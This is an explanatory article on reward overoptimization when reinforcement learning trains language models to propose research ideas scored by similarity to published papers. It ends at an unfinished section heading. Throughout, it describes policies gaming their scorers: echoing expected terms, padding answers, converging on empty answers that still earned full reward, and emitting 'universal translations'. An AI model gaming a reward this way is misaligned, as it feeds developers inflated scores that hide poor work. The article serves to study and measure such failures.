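# Overoptimization of idea-similarity rewards in reinforcement learning for science

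## What is an idea-similarity reward, and when is it overoptimized?

An idea-similarity reward is a training signal for language models that propose research ideas. The model receives a research question and writes an idea. A second model, the scorer, compares that idea with one from a real paper, the reference idea, and returns a higher score the closer the two are. Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own outputs instead of on examples to imitate, and it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The model being trained is called the policy, and the version before reinforcement learning is called the starting model.

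Little work on such rewards has been published, and it is recent. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 2.5 on machine-learning papers. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to predict a paper's main insight from two of the papers it builds on.

### Published papers in place of an answer key

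In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the correct one, and reinforcement learning has done well there. No such check exists for research ideas. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, that an idea has to be new and also correct, plausible, feasible or useful. Bizarre or routine proposals can meet one of these requirements without the other. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes time as a further obstacle, because nobody knows whether an idea is true until someone tests it, and whether it is surprising depends on what the field already believes. With the settings that Salimi and colleagues list (320 questions, 8 answers to each and 15 passes through the data), one training run produces about 38,000 ideas, which is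 too many to test.

A developer could ask a language model to rate each idea's novelty directly. Salimi and colleagues decided against this because, they argue, language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. They cite a 2023 paper on grading chatbot answers, a task quite different from judging research ideas. A better reason is the finding, cited in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, that model-rated novelty correlates negatively with how well ideas fare in hindsight.

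A published paper reflects expert judgment indirectly, since reviewers have accepted it. Salimi and colleagues took accepted papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025 and kept roughly the higher-scoring half. They dropped papers that appeared before the policy's knowledge cutoff so that the policy could not recall them. They also dropped surveys and pure evaluations, which contain no new method to match.

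### One training step

Before training starts, a language model extracts from each paper a question that states the problem and a reference idea that solves it. The question must not give the solution away, or the policy could earn the reward by paraphrasing the question. The extraction prompt of Salimi and colleagues therefore bans any mention of the paper's method, data types or findings and recommends fewer than 20 words. Even so, it is hard to keep every hint of the solution out of the question. The prompt's worked example concerns a neural network that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and its question asks for a more efficient prediction "without hand-engineered features", which already points toward methods that learn their own features. Salimi and colleagues first extracted the reference ideas from abstracts, but switched to the full text because the ideas were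 not specific enough. The judge's prompts still label the reference text an abstract.

The policy sees only the question. It writes a group of answers, eight in both systems, with enough randomness that they differ. The scorer compares each answer with the reference idea and returns a reward $r_i$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind both systems, then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far the answer stands above or below its own group. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, give the formula as

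$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, within a limit on how far a single step can move the policy.

Suppose the scorer gives yes/no verdicts and accepts two answers out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected answer −0.58. If the scorer accepts only one, that answer gets +2.65. If it accepts none, or all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A lone accepted answer therefore gets the strongest reinforcement, even if the scorer was wrong to accept it. Salimi and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, whose advantage is $r_i - \bar r$, according to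 *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026). With this variant, a lone accepted answer still gets a larger advantage than each of two accepted answers, but the gap is smaller (+0.875 versus +0.75). Salimi and colleagues' description of the method is not quite consistent, because the overview drops the standard deviation but the printed formula starts from a standardized advantage.

The only feedback the policy receives in this procedure is the advantage. It is not given the reference idea or the scorer's reasons, and the procedure doesn't record why an answer scored well.

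### Three kinds of scorer

The cheapest scorer is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The embedding model has learned from large collections of text which passages belong close together, usually without human judgments of whether two research ideas are the same. To turn the cosine into a yes/no reward, the developer has to pick a threshold, which Salimi and colleagues tuned by hand when they tried this scorer.

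A trained reward model learns from human or machine ratings of the task, or of a similar one. PrefBERT, built by Li and colleagues, is a small example with 150 million parameters. They trained it on about 19,000 examples, each containing a reference answer, a generated answer, and a grade $s$ from 1 to 5 for the generated answer judged against the reference. The grade is rescaled to a target between 0 and 1, $(s-1)/4$, and training minimizes the squared difference between the model's prediction and that target. Li and colleagues built PrefBERT for general long-form answers, such as explanations and instructions, and did not test it on research ideas. They wanted to replace ROUGE, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings, because both agree poorly with human preferences on long answers.

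The third kind is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare two texts. It learns to compare texts in its ordinary training, and the developer states the standard of comparison in the prompt. Human ratings can still influence the judge indirectly. For example, Salimi and colleagues checked more than fifty prompting strategies against expert labels. Their final judge uses three copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B: two "Analysts" that debate whether the texts match and an "Evaluator" that returns yes or no.

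Other judges return a rating, which depends heavily on how the scale is worded. On the 1-to-10 rubric of He-Yueya and colleagues, an idea that misses a core mechanism scores 5 or 6. Under the Evaluator's instructions in *Debate as Reward*, an idea counts as a match even if only some of the main parts align. The same pair of texts could therefore earn full reward in one system and a middling grade in the other. All three kinds of scorer make mistakes. Of the scorers Salimi and colleagues compared, embedding similarity accepted the most false matches.

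### A running example

*Debate as Reward* includes a condensed judgment that illustrates the comparison. The research question is how to make variational estimation of mutual information more flexible and accurate in high dimensions, and the reference idea is to use normalizing flows.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A person's height has substantial mutual information with their shoe size but almost none with their birthday. Calculating it exactly requires the full probability distributions of both quantities, but researchers usually have only samples. A variational estimator chooses a family of distributions that are easy to compute with, fits one of them to the samples, and uses it in place of the true distribution. If the family is too simple (only bell curves, say), the estimate can be far off.

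A normalizing flow builds a richer family of distributions by stretching and bending a simple distribution through a chain of learned, reversible transformations. Because every step is reversible, the exact probability density can be computed at any point, however odd the final shape.

The generated idea in the published judgment proposed this same use of flows. One Analyst leaned toward rejection because the idea lacked the paper's theoretical guarantee and its application to experimental design. The other classed those as supporting details, the first then agreed, and the Evaluator gave a reward of 1. The verdict looks reasonable, but it depended on which parts of the paper count as its core, and two careful experts could disagree about that.

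Four invented answers to the same question will be useful from here on. No model wrote them.

- *The honest match (invented):* "Replace the bell-curve family in the variational estimator with a normalizing flow. Fit the flow to the samples while tightening the bound on mutual information, so that the approximation can take whatever shape the data have."
- *The echo (invented):* "A flexible variational framework for mutual information, with flow-based expressiveness, invertible density transformations and tight bounds for accurate high-dimensional estimation."
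- *The list (invented):* "Estimate mutual information with normalizing flows, diffusion models, variational autoencoders, kernel density estimates, nearest-neighbor distances, contrastive bounds, adversarial critics, copulas, random projections or ensembles of small networks."
- *The padded answer (invented):* "Estimating mutual information is an important and challenging problem with many applications. Building on recent advances, we propose a principled, scalable and robust approach that uses a more expressive family of distributions, and that researchers can extend, refine and adapt to a wide range of settings."

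A researcher could learn what to build only from the honest match. The echo uses the right vocabulary but doesn't specify what the flow should approximate. The list includes the right method along with nine others, and gives no reason to prefer any of them. Without its filler, the padded answer amounts to "use a more expressive family", which restates the question.

### Two gaps between the score and a good idea

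If a scorer accepts the echo as equivalent to the reference idea, that is a false positive, a match that experts would reject. A scorer can also make the opposite error and reject a genuine match because the wording is unfamiliar. Experts can measure both errors by reading pairs of ideas and deciding for themselves which pairs match.

An idea can match a published paper without being good. Reviewers accept some weak papers, and an idea that faithfully matches one of them earns full reward. A good idea may also match no paper at all. Suppose the policy answers the example question with a new nearest-neighbor estimator that would outperform flows. A perfectly accurate scorer gives it zero because it is not the reference idea. He-Yueya and colleagues concede that the reference is only one of many possible next ideas, and Salimi and colleagues list among their limitations that the reward may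 favor proposals that resemble well-known literature over more radical ones. A more accurate scorer does not reduce this gap between similarity and quality, and an expert benchmark of matching accuracy does not measure it.

A formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* restates, covers both gaps at once. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average score that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J^*(\pi)$ the average true quality of its answers. The pair of measures is hackable if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist such that

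$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

A reward is hackable if one policy can score higher than another and yet be worse. Skalse and colleagues found that a reward is unhackable only under very restrictive conditions (cited in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). An idea-similarity reward is therefore almost certainly hackable, and the practical question is whether training moves the policy toward the worse answers.

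### When training goes too far

Overoptimization is continuing to train a model after higher scores stop corresponding to better ideas. An exploit is a way of writing that raises the score without improving the idea. The echo, the list and the padded answer would be exploits if a scorer accepted them. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization more narrowly, as the regime in which a higher score strictly lowers true quality. The definition here also includes the plateau before that decline, where further training doesn't improve quality.

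The typical curve comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and called its score "gold". They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized policies against the smaller ones. At first both scores rose. Later the score in training kept climbing while the gold score leveled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

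$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the scorer. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so the smaller $\beta$ is relative to $\alpha$, the further a policy can move before quality declines. With research ideas the curve one cares about is expert-rated quality, and Gao and colleagues did not measure that. Their result carries over as an expectation about shape, and their constants do not carry over at all.

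A score that outruns quality is not yet a sign of decline. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for lucky noise, and with normally distributed quality and noise the real share of the apparent gain is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

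If the two variances are equal, half the gain in score is real. Quality keeps rising as the score rises, but more slowly. Quality can fall only if the scorer's errors have some other structure, such as a pattern that the policy can learn to produce.

Suppose that a group of eight contains the honest match and the echo, and that the scorer accepts only those two. Each gets the same advantage, +1.73. But the honest match solves one problem, while the recipe behind the echo is an exploit that works for almost any question. Over hundreds of questions, the exploit will probably earn more reward than honest problem-solving, so the accumulated updates will favor it.

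*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a severe case of overoptimization in a GRPO experiment on a different task, where a verifier accepted or rejected answers to problems with known solutions. During training, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and both moved in the same directions in all five repetitions. More than half of the starting model's accepted answers were already wrong, so the exploit was present before training began.

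Salimi and colleagues report a training run on research ideas that lacked an initial period in which reward and idea quality rose together. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training questions), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. The reward curve alone looked like that of a successful run, but the researchers read samples that had received a reward of 1 and found that the policy had converged on answers containing no idea at all.

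## How accurate are similarity scorers before training begins?

In the run that ended with empty answers, the scorer's weakness became apparent only after the policy had exploited it. To find such weaknesses earlier, Salimi and colleagues compared the outputs of six kinds of scorer with expert labels. They reported precision, the share of accepted ideas that match the reference, and recall, the share of matching ideas that the scorer accepts.

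### Six scorers and 177 labeled ideas

The benchmark contains 177 items. Each has a research question, the abstract of the source paper, and an idea that a policy wrote in one of several training runs. Some of the ideas are exploits. Seven experts decided by majority vote whether each idea matched the abstract, and met to resolve disagreements. Salimi and colleagues ran every scorer five times on the full benchmark, averaged the results, and reported the best configuration of each kind of scorer. Accuracy is the share of all the scorer's verdicts that agree with the experts.

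| Scorer | What it compares | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Vectors of the abstract, question and idea | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Keyword heuristics | Methodological terms | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Structured compliance | A checklist of the method's elements | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Single-call judge | Both texts, in one prompt | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Multi-stage novelty | Topic, specificity, then novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
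| Multi-agent judge | Core methods, after a debate | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Embedding similarity found the most true matches, but more than 40% of the ideas it accepted were not true matches. Salimi and colleagues say its results were hard to interpret and depended heavily on the threshold. *HindSight* (2026), which matches generated ideas to later papers, used a threshold of 0.96 with SPECTER2, an embedding model trained on citation links. Nearly all similarities between texts on AI and machine learning fell between 0.91 and 0.98, so shifting the threshold by 0.01 can change many results.

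The keyword scorer missed more than three quarters of the true matches, presumably because the policy often described the same method in other words. It also accepted ideas that shared the paper's terms but not its concept. Structured compliance required an idea to cover only most of the method's listed elements, for example 80%, so some ideas passed despite omitting some of them. Long answers and superficial overlap in wording biased the single-call judge.

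The multi-stage scorer imitates peer review by checking that an idea is on topic and names a specific method before comparing novelty. Salimi and colleagues write that this closed some loopholes but introduced "novelty-manipulation artifacts", which probably means that ideas scored higher by sounding new. They report no false positives for the multi-agent judge, but it rejected 70% of the true matches.

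Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing these scorers because about 70% of the items are non-matches (the next calculation shows why). A scorer that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 0.70. The single-call judge has the highest accuracy, and the embedding scorer's accuracy is almost as high as the multi-agent judge's.

### From precision to error rates

Precision depends on both the scorer and how many true matches the test set contains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore describes a judge by its sensitivity and specificity instead. Sensitivity is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of non-matches that the judge rejects, and 1 minus specificity is the false-positive rate, the share of non-matches that it accepts. Salimi and colleagues translate a precision of 0.85 into "15% false positives", but that 15% is a share of the rewarded ideas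 and is a poor guide to the false-positive rate.

They do not print the false-positive rates or the number of true matches, but both follow from their table by arithmetic. Let $T$ be the number of true matches, $P$ the precision, $R$ the recall and $A$ the accuracy. The scorer misses $(1-R)T$ matches and wrongly accepts $RT(1-P)/P$ ideas, and together these must equal its total number of errors:

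$$T\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right] = 177\,(1-A).$$

For the single-call judge, the bracket is 0.596 and the right-hand side is 31.9, so $T$ is about 53. The six rows give values from 52 to 57, and rounding and averaging over runs can explain the spread. The paper's F1 scores can be used to check this estimate. The usual F1, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.62 for the single-call judge, but the paper prints 0.75. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 for matches and the F1 for non-matches, agrees with all six printed values to within about 0.01 if there are 53 matches.

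If there are 53 matches and 124 non-matches, the single-call judge accepts about 26 of the matches and 4.6 of the non-matches, a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Embedding similarity accepts about 37 matches and 26 non-matches, a false-positive rate of 21%. With 57 matches, the rates would be 4.1% and 24%, so the uncertainty about $T$, the number of matches, has little effect on them.

### When true matches are rare

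About 30% of the benchmark's ideas are true matches. A policy at the start of training probably produces a far smaller share, since the reward was near zero early in the failed run. Salimi and colleagues do not report the actual share, so the 2% used here is an assumption.

Out of 1,000 ideas, 20 then match and 980 do not. The single-call judge accepts about 10 of the 20 and 36 of the 980. Only 21% of the ideas it rewards are true matches, although its error rates are exactly those of the benchmark. Embedding similarity accepts 14 matches and 209 non-matches, for a precision of 6%. In general, with a match rate $m$ and a false-positive rate $F$,

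$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rm}{Rm + F(1-m)}.$$

The next table applies this formula to all six scorers. All its numbers are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, assuming 53 matches. $J$ is recall minus the false-positive rate.

| Scorer | False-positive rate | $J$ | Precision if 30% match | Precision if 2% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 21% | 0.48 | 58% | 6% |
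| Keyword heuristics | 2.6% | 0.20 | 79% | 15% |
| Structured compliance | 5.0% | 0.42 | 80% | 16% |
| Single-call judge | 3.7% | 0.45 | 85% | 21% |
| Multi-stage novelty | 2.0% | 0.40 | 90% | 30% |
| Multi-agent judge | 0% observed | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |

When true matches are rare, the reward curve can also greatly overstate the match rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* warns that a judge's raw acceptance rate is a biased estimate of the true rate. With 2% true matches, the average reward would be 0.046 from the single-call judge and 0.22 from embedding similarity.

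The strict judge accepts too few ideas to give the policy much to learn from. At a recall of 0.30 and no false positives, it accepts 0.6% of the ideas. If the matches are spread evenly over the questions, only about 5% of the groups of eight contain an accepted answer. In the smaller training set of 320 questions, the policy would therefore learn from only about 15 questions per epoch. Embedding similarity would accept at least one answer in about 87% of the groups, but almost always a wrong one.

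### How much a perfect score proves

The multi-agent judge accepted about 16 of the 53 true matches, a recall of 0.30. Its precision was perfect, so it also rejected all of the roughly 124 non-matches. Those non-matches are a better basis for estimating its false-positive rate than the 16 accepted ideas.

If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction $F$ of non-matches, the chance that it accepts none of 124 independent non-matches is $(1-F)^{124}$. This chance falls to 5% when $F$ is 2.4%, so at 95% confidence the data are compatible with any rate up to 2.4%. At that upper limit, and with 2% true matches, the judge's precision would be about 20%, roughly the same as the estimate for the single-call judge. The true rate may well be lower, but even a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of non-matches would have a 29% chance of accepting none on this benchmark, and its precision would be 38% with the same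 share of true matches.

The five runs do not lower this limit, because the judge saw the same 124 ideas each time. Treating the runs as 620 separate non-matches would wrongly lower it to about 0.5%. Repeated runs show whether the judge's verdicts on those ideas are stable, but not how it would judge other ideas. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether a confidence interval reflects the sampling of test items or repeated runs of the judge. Salimi and colleagues give only the standard deviation of precision across runs, which is 0.00 for the multi-agent judge and 0.05 for embedding similarity. They do not explain what varied in the embedding runs, which is odd because the same texts and threshold should produce the same verdicts every time.

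Salimi and colleagues used the same 177 items to choose among more than fifty prompting strategies and many arrangements of agents, and to report the winner's score. A judge chosen because it made no errors on one set will tend to do somewhat worse on a new one, and they describe no second set for testing the final choice. A judge can also reach high precision by accepting very few ideas. One arrangement that they discarded had perfect precision but a recall of 0.033, which amounts to fewer than two accepted ideas.

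The non-matches include exploits, which may be harder to judge than the ordinary bad ideas of a starting model. If so, the error rates of 3.7% and 21% overstate the errors at the beginning of training. But those exploits arose in earlier runs, against whatever scorer was then in use. If that was often a single-call judge, the benchmark is especially hard for single-call judges and contains few of the texts that a policy would develop against the multi-agent judge.

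The experts' labels have some error too. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark for research plans, two annotators answered yes/no questions about 30 generated plans and agreed on 88.4% of them. Salimi and colleagues had seven experts and a less fine-grained task, a single match verdict, but they do not report how often the experts agreed. A few disputed labels would matter a good deal to a claim of zero errors.

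*Idea2Plan* also found that every LLM judge it tested produced more false positives than false negatives. In Salimi and colleagues' benchmark, only embedding similarity did so. The single-call judge missed about 27 matches and wrongly accepted fewer than 5 non-matches. Salimi and colleagues had revised their prompts many times to stop false rewards, which may explain the difference. A judge's leniency on one task does not reliably predict its leniency on another.

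### Is precision the right thing to maximize?

Salimi and colleagues accept the low recall deliberately, arguing that failing to reward some good ideas does less harm than rewarding exploits. Experiments in mathematics support the direction of this claim. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added errors to a verifier and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model scored 48.4 with the clean verifier, 47.8 with a 10% false-negative rate, and 46.8 with a 10% false-positive rate. False positives lowered the score by only one point more than false negatives did, and these errors were random, so the policy could not learn to cause them.

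For random errors there is a theory that ranks scorers quite differently. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how learning depends on Youden's index,

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Training moves in the right direction on average when $J$ is positive and in the wrong direction when it is negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that the learning signal is exactly proportional to $J$ if the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, as Dr. GRPO does. By this measure, embedding similarity is the best of the six scorers, at 0.48, and the multi-agent judge is second to last, at 0.30.

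The two rankings conflict because $J$ does not depend on the match rate. Suppose a scorer accepts 21% of non-matches at random. Most of the reward then goes to wrong ideas, but every kind of wrong idea is rewarded at the same rate, so subtracting the group's mean cancels the effect on average. True matches are still rewarded more often, so training makes them more likely, though slowly and with a lot of noise. A precision of 6% therefore need not ruin training by itself.

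Scoring errors do ruin training if the wrongly rewarded ideas have something in common. Two experiments in the survey by Gupta and Joshi show how much this can matter. In the first, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. In the second, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

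Idea scorers seem closer to the second case. The errors that Salimi and colleagues describe have recognizable causes, such as length, shared wording and partial coverage, and a policy can easily produce all of these, so their preference for precision is reasonable. But the benchmark's error rates do not distinguish scattered errors from patterned ones, which makes reading the false positives more informative than counting them. A scorer with few false positives, all of one kind, could be more dangerous than a scorer with many unrelated ones.

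### Why a fixed benchmark ages

Training can change the mix of non-matching ideas as well as the match rate, and this can raise a scorer's false-positive rate. Suppose that 0.5% of a starting model's non-matching ideas resemble the echo from the running example, and that the scorer accepts all of these but only 3.2% of the other non-matches. Its false-positive rate is then 3.7%, and a sample of 124 non-matches has about an even chance of containing no echo. If training raises the echo's share to half of the non-matches, the false-positive rate rises to 52%, even though the scorer and its benchmark result are unchanged.

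*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes this shift mathematically. Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers among those the scorer accepts, that is, one minus its precision on the policy's current output. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in the model's parameters that raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers fastest. Under idealized continuous training, $q$ grows exactly when

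$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor wrongly accepted answers even more. It can also be negative, which limits the errors. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so errors that already receive much of the reward tend to gain more of it. For the single-call judge, $q$ is 0.15 on the benchmark but 0.79 at a match rate of 2%, which makes this term about five times as large, all else equal. The derivation assumes that the scorer accepts every correct answer. None of the six scorers comes close to doing so, so the formula explains the mechanism but cannot predict a particular run.

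Evidence from other tasks indicates that a scorer's accuracy before training does not predict how it behaves during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned verifier for mathematics graded fixed answers accurately, but training collapsed when it supplied the reward. A stronger model regraded samples from each checkpoint and found that their correctness fell steeply toward the end. The same verifier before fine-tuning caused no such instability.

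*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured a judge's errors before and during training. The judges decided which rubric criteria an answer to a medical or scientific question had met, and a panel of three stronger models checked their verdicts. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave unjustified credit in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its scientific ones. The measurements during training covered only criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. The share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

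The stronger judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the model behind the multi-agent judge. Before training, about 5% of its verdicts were unjustified credits. Among newly gained credits, 15% to 28% were unjustified, with no upward trend. These percentages have different denominators, so the increase does not mean that the judge got worse. But errors can be rare among all verdicts and still common among those from which the policy learns something new. The steady rate is encouraging for idea scorers built on the same model, although checking a rubric is easier than deciding whether two research ideas are the same.

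Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the judges' errors by type and found that the proportions hardly changed during training. The policy mostly produced more of the types of error that were there from the start. If idea scorers behave similarly, a benchmark could contain an example of every important exploit and still badly underestimate how often they will occur.

Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that scorers that compare an answer with a reference become less accurate during training, because the main evidence comes from a verifier that had no reference. That verifier's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers became stronger. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Salimi and colleagues' benchmark partly does this, since its ideas came from training runs,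 but they report no error rates for the final judge on the outputs of the policy trained with it.

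## Why does repeating the expected terms raise the score?

Rewarding shared wording is one of the easiest scoring errors for a policy to exploit. In the running example, a text about normalizing flows and mutual information will resemble the reference idea whether or not it describes a method that could work. There is little direct evidence from research ideas, and Salimi and colleagues did not report how often their policies exploited the single-call judge's tendency to reward shared wording. Better measurements exist for translation and other writing tasks in which a scorer also compares an output with a reference text.

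### What each scorer measures

The effect is easiest to see with plain word counts. For example, the reference idea might be this invented sentence: "A variational estimator of mutual information with normalizing flows as expressive variational distributions." If we leave out function words and ignore word endings, it contains eight different words, and "variational" occurs twice. The counts form a vector, so the cosine formula applies to them as it does to embeddings. A simple keyword scorer would instead check how many of the eight words appear in the answer.

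| Answer (all invented) | Cosine of word counts | Reference words present |
|---|---|---|
| The honest match | 0.53 | 6 of 8 |
| The echo | 0.51 | 6 of 8 |
| The question: "How to make variational estimation of mutual information more flexible and accurate in high dimensions" | 0.50 | 4 of 8 |
| The opposite claim: "Avoid normalizing flows, because expressive variational distributions make a mutual information estimator worse." | 0.82 | 8 of 8 |
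| A string of terms: "Expressive normalizing flows, variational mutual information estimation" | 0.91 | 7 of 8 |
| A reworded match: "Send Gaussian noise through a chain of learned reversible maps, and use its density in place of the unknown posterior when bounding the dependence between two quantities." | 0.00 | 0 of 8 |

Neither measure distinguishes the honest match from the echo, and repeating the question gets almost the same cosine. The opposite claim scores much higher than all three. The string of terms has the highest cosine because it contains almost nothing else. Each explanatory word missing from the reference lengthens the answer's vector and lowers the cosine, so a policy trained on this score would learn to omit explanations.

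A trained embedding model would probably rate the reworded match well above zero, because it would represent a chain of reversible maps as related to normalizing flows. But it may have learned little about the difference between two claims on the same topic. Such models often train on pairs of texts that belong together, with the other texts in the same batch treated as non-matches. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains its embedding model this way on Chinese and Tibetan sentence pairs. If most of the non-matches concern other subjects, the model can rule them out by subject alone, so training does little to teach it the difference between a text that recommends flows and one that warns against them.

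An LLM judge can notice that the echo contains no recipe, but it also sees the reference, so it can fill in the connection that the echo leaves out. At the end of their prompt for the Analysts, Salimi and colleagues ask how many of the paper's core elements the idea reflects and how many it lacks. The echo mentions a variational framework, flows and tight bounds, and a lenient judge could count each as an element of the method.

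Breaking the method into elements still seems to help. When Salimi and colleagues removed the Analyst, which did this breakdown, from an earlier four-role version of their judge, precision fell to 0.78. They attribute the drop to the remaining agents accepting ideas that resembled the paper superficially but followed a different logic.

### How a policy echoes a text it never sees

The question supplies many of the expected terms. The echo contains six of the eight reference words, and four of those six ("variational", "mutual", "information" and "estimation") are in the question, so the policy has to guess only "flow" and "expressive". In Salimi and colleagues' pipeline, the model that writes the question has read the paper's title and abstract, including the solution. A word like "variational" is hard to avoid because the problem is about variational estimators, but it rules out most other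 ways of estimating mutual information.

The policy can guess many of the remaining terms from its knowledge of the field. Normalizing flows are a standard way to make a variational distribution more flexible, so a policy that mentioned them in response to every request for flexibility would sometimes be right. The policy also writes 120 answers to each question over a training run, and the reward shows which ones the scorer accepted. It may therefore learn the terms that work for a particular training question, which would raise the reward without helping on new questions.

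A shared writing style can also raise the similarity score. In Salimi and colleagues' system, one language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reference ideas, under instructions to describe only the mechanism and leave out datasets and results. The policy's prompt contains similar instructions. In *MoRI*, Gu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to work out a method from a paper's background and motivation. They had a language model extract the method sections, remove the citations and turn the formulas into ordinary prose, so that the policy would not have to match arbitrary symbols. This is sensible, but it also gives thousands of references the same style. A policy that learns this style will probably score higher under an embedding scorer, whatever its ideas are. The size of this effect is unknown.

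### Translations that matched every reference

Machine translation has an older and more extreme example. BLEURT is a learned metric that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, and it agrees with human ratings better than word-matching metrics do. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used BLEURT and five other metrics as training signals. For each sentence, the system generated twelve candidate translations, scored them, and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO also compares candidates with each other, though its details differ.

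Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its score on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference translation, fell from 28.4 to zero. The model had begun to translate unrelated sentences into the same German text, a slightly garbled review praising a hotel's location and staff. It produced this exact text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386, together more than a third of the test set.

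BLEURT gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the letter "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. This goes beyond echoing, because the hotel review shares no terms with these references and its score had stopped depending on them. The equivalent for research ideas would be a paragraph that scores well against any machine-learning paper. Scoring the policy's answers against the wrong papers could reveal one.

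Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation model's training data, parallel texts that contained many hotel reviews and so made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT's training data, which drew on similar sources, led the metric to score these sentences too highly. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the reviews. Reference ideas from two machine-learning conferences are also narrow and repeat many phrases, so a model rewarded for similarity to them could learn to produce those phrases for the same reason.

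The failure also depended on the language pair. Training on BLEURT raised scores on other learned metrics when the models translated into English, but sharply lowered them when the models translated out of English. A scorer that stays reliable during training in one field may therefore fail in another.

A second metric, BARTScore, rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. A German-to-English model trained to maximize this score produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!". Training on the embedding-based metric BERTScore did not cause this kind of collapse.

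Yan and colleagues prevented the BLEURT collapse either by mixing in ordinary training on the reference translations, with a weight of 40% or 60%, or by combining BLEURT with another metric. Training on the references is less attractive for research ideas because it teaches the policy to reproduce one published solution word for word when many others may be valid.

### Keeping the solution out of the question

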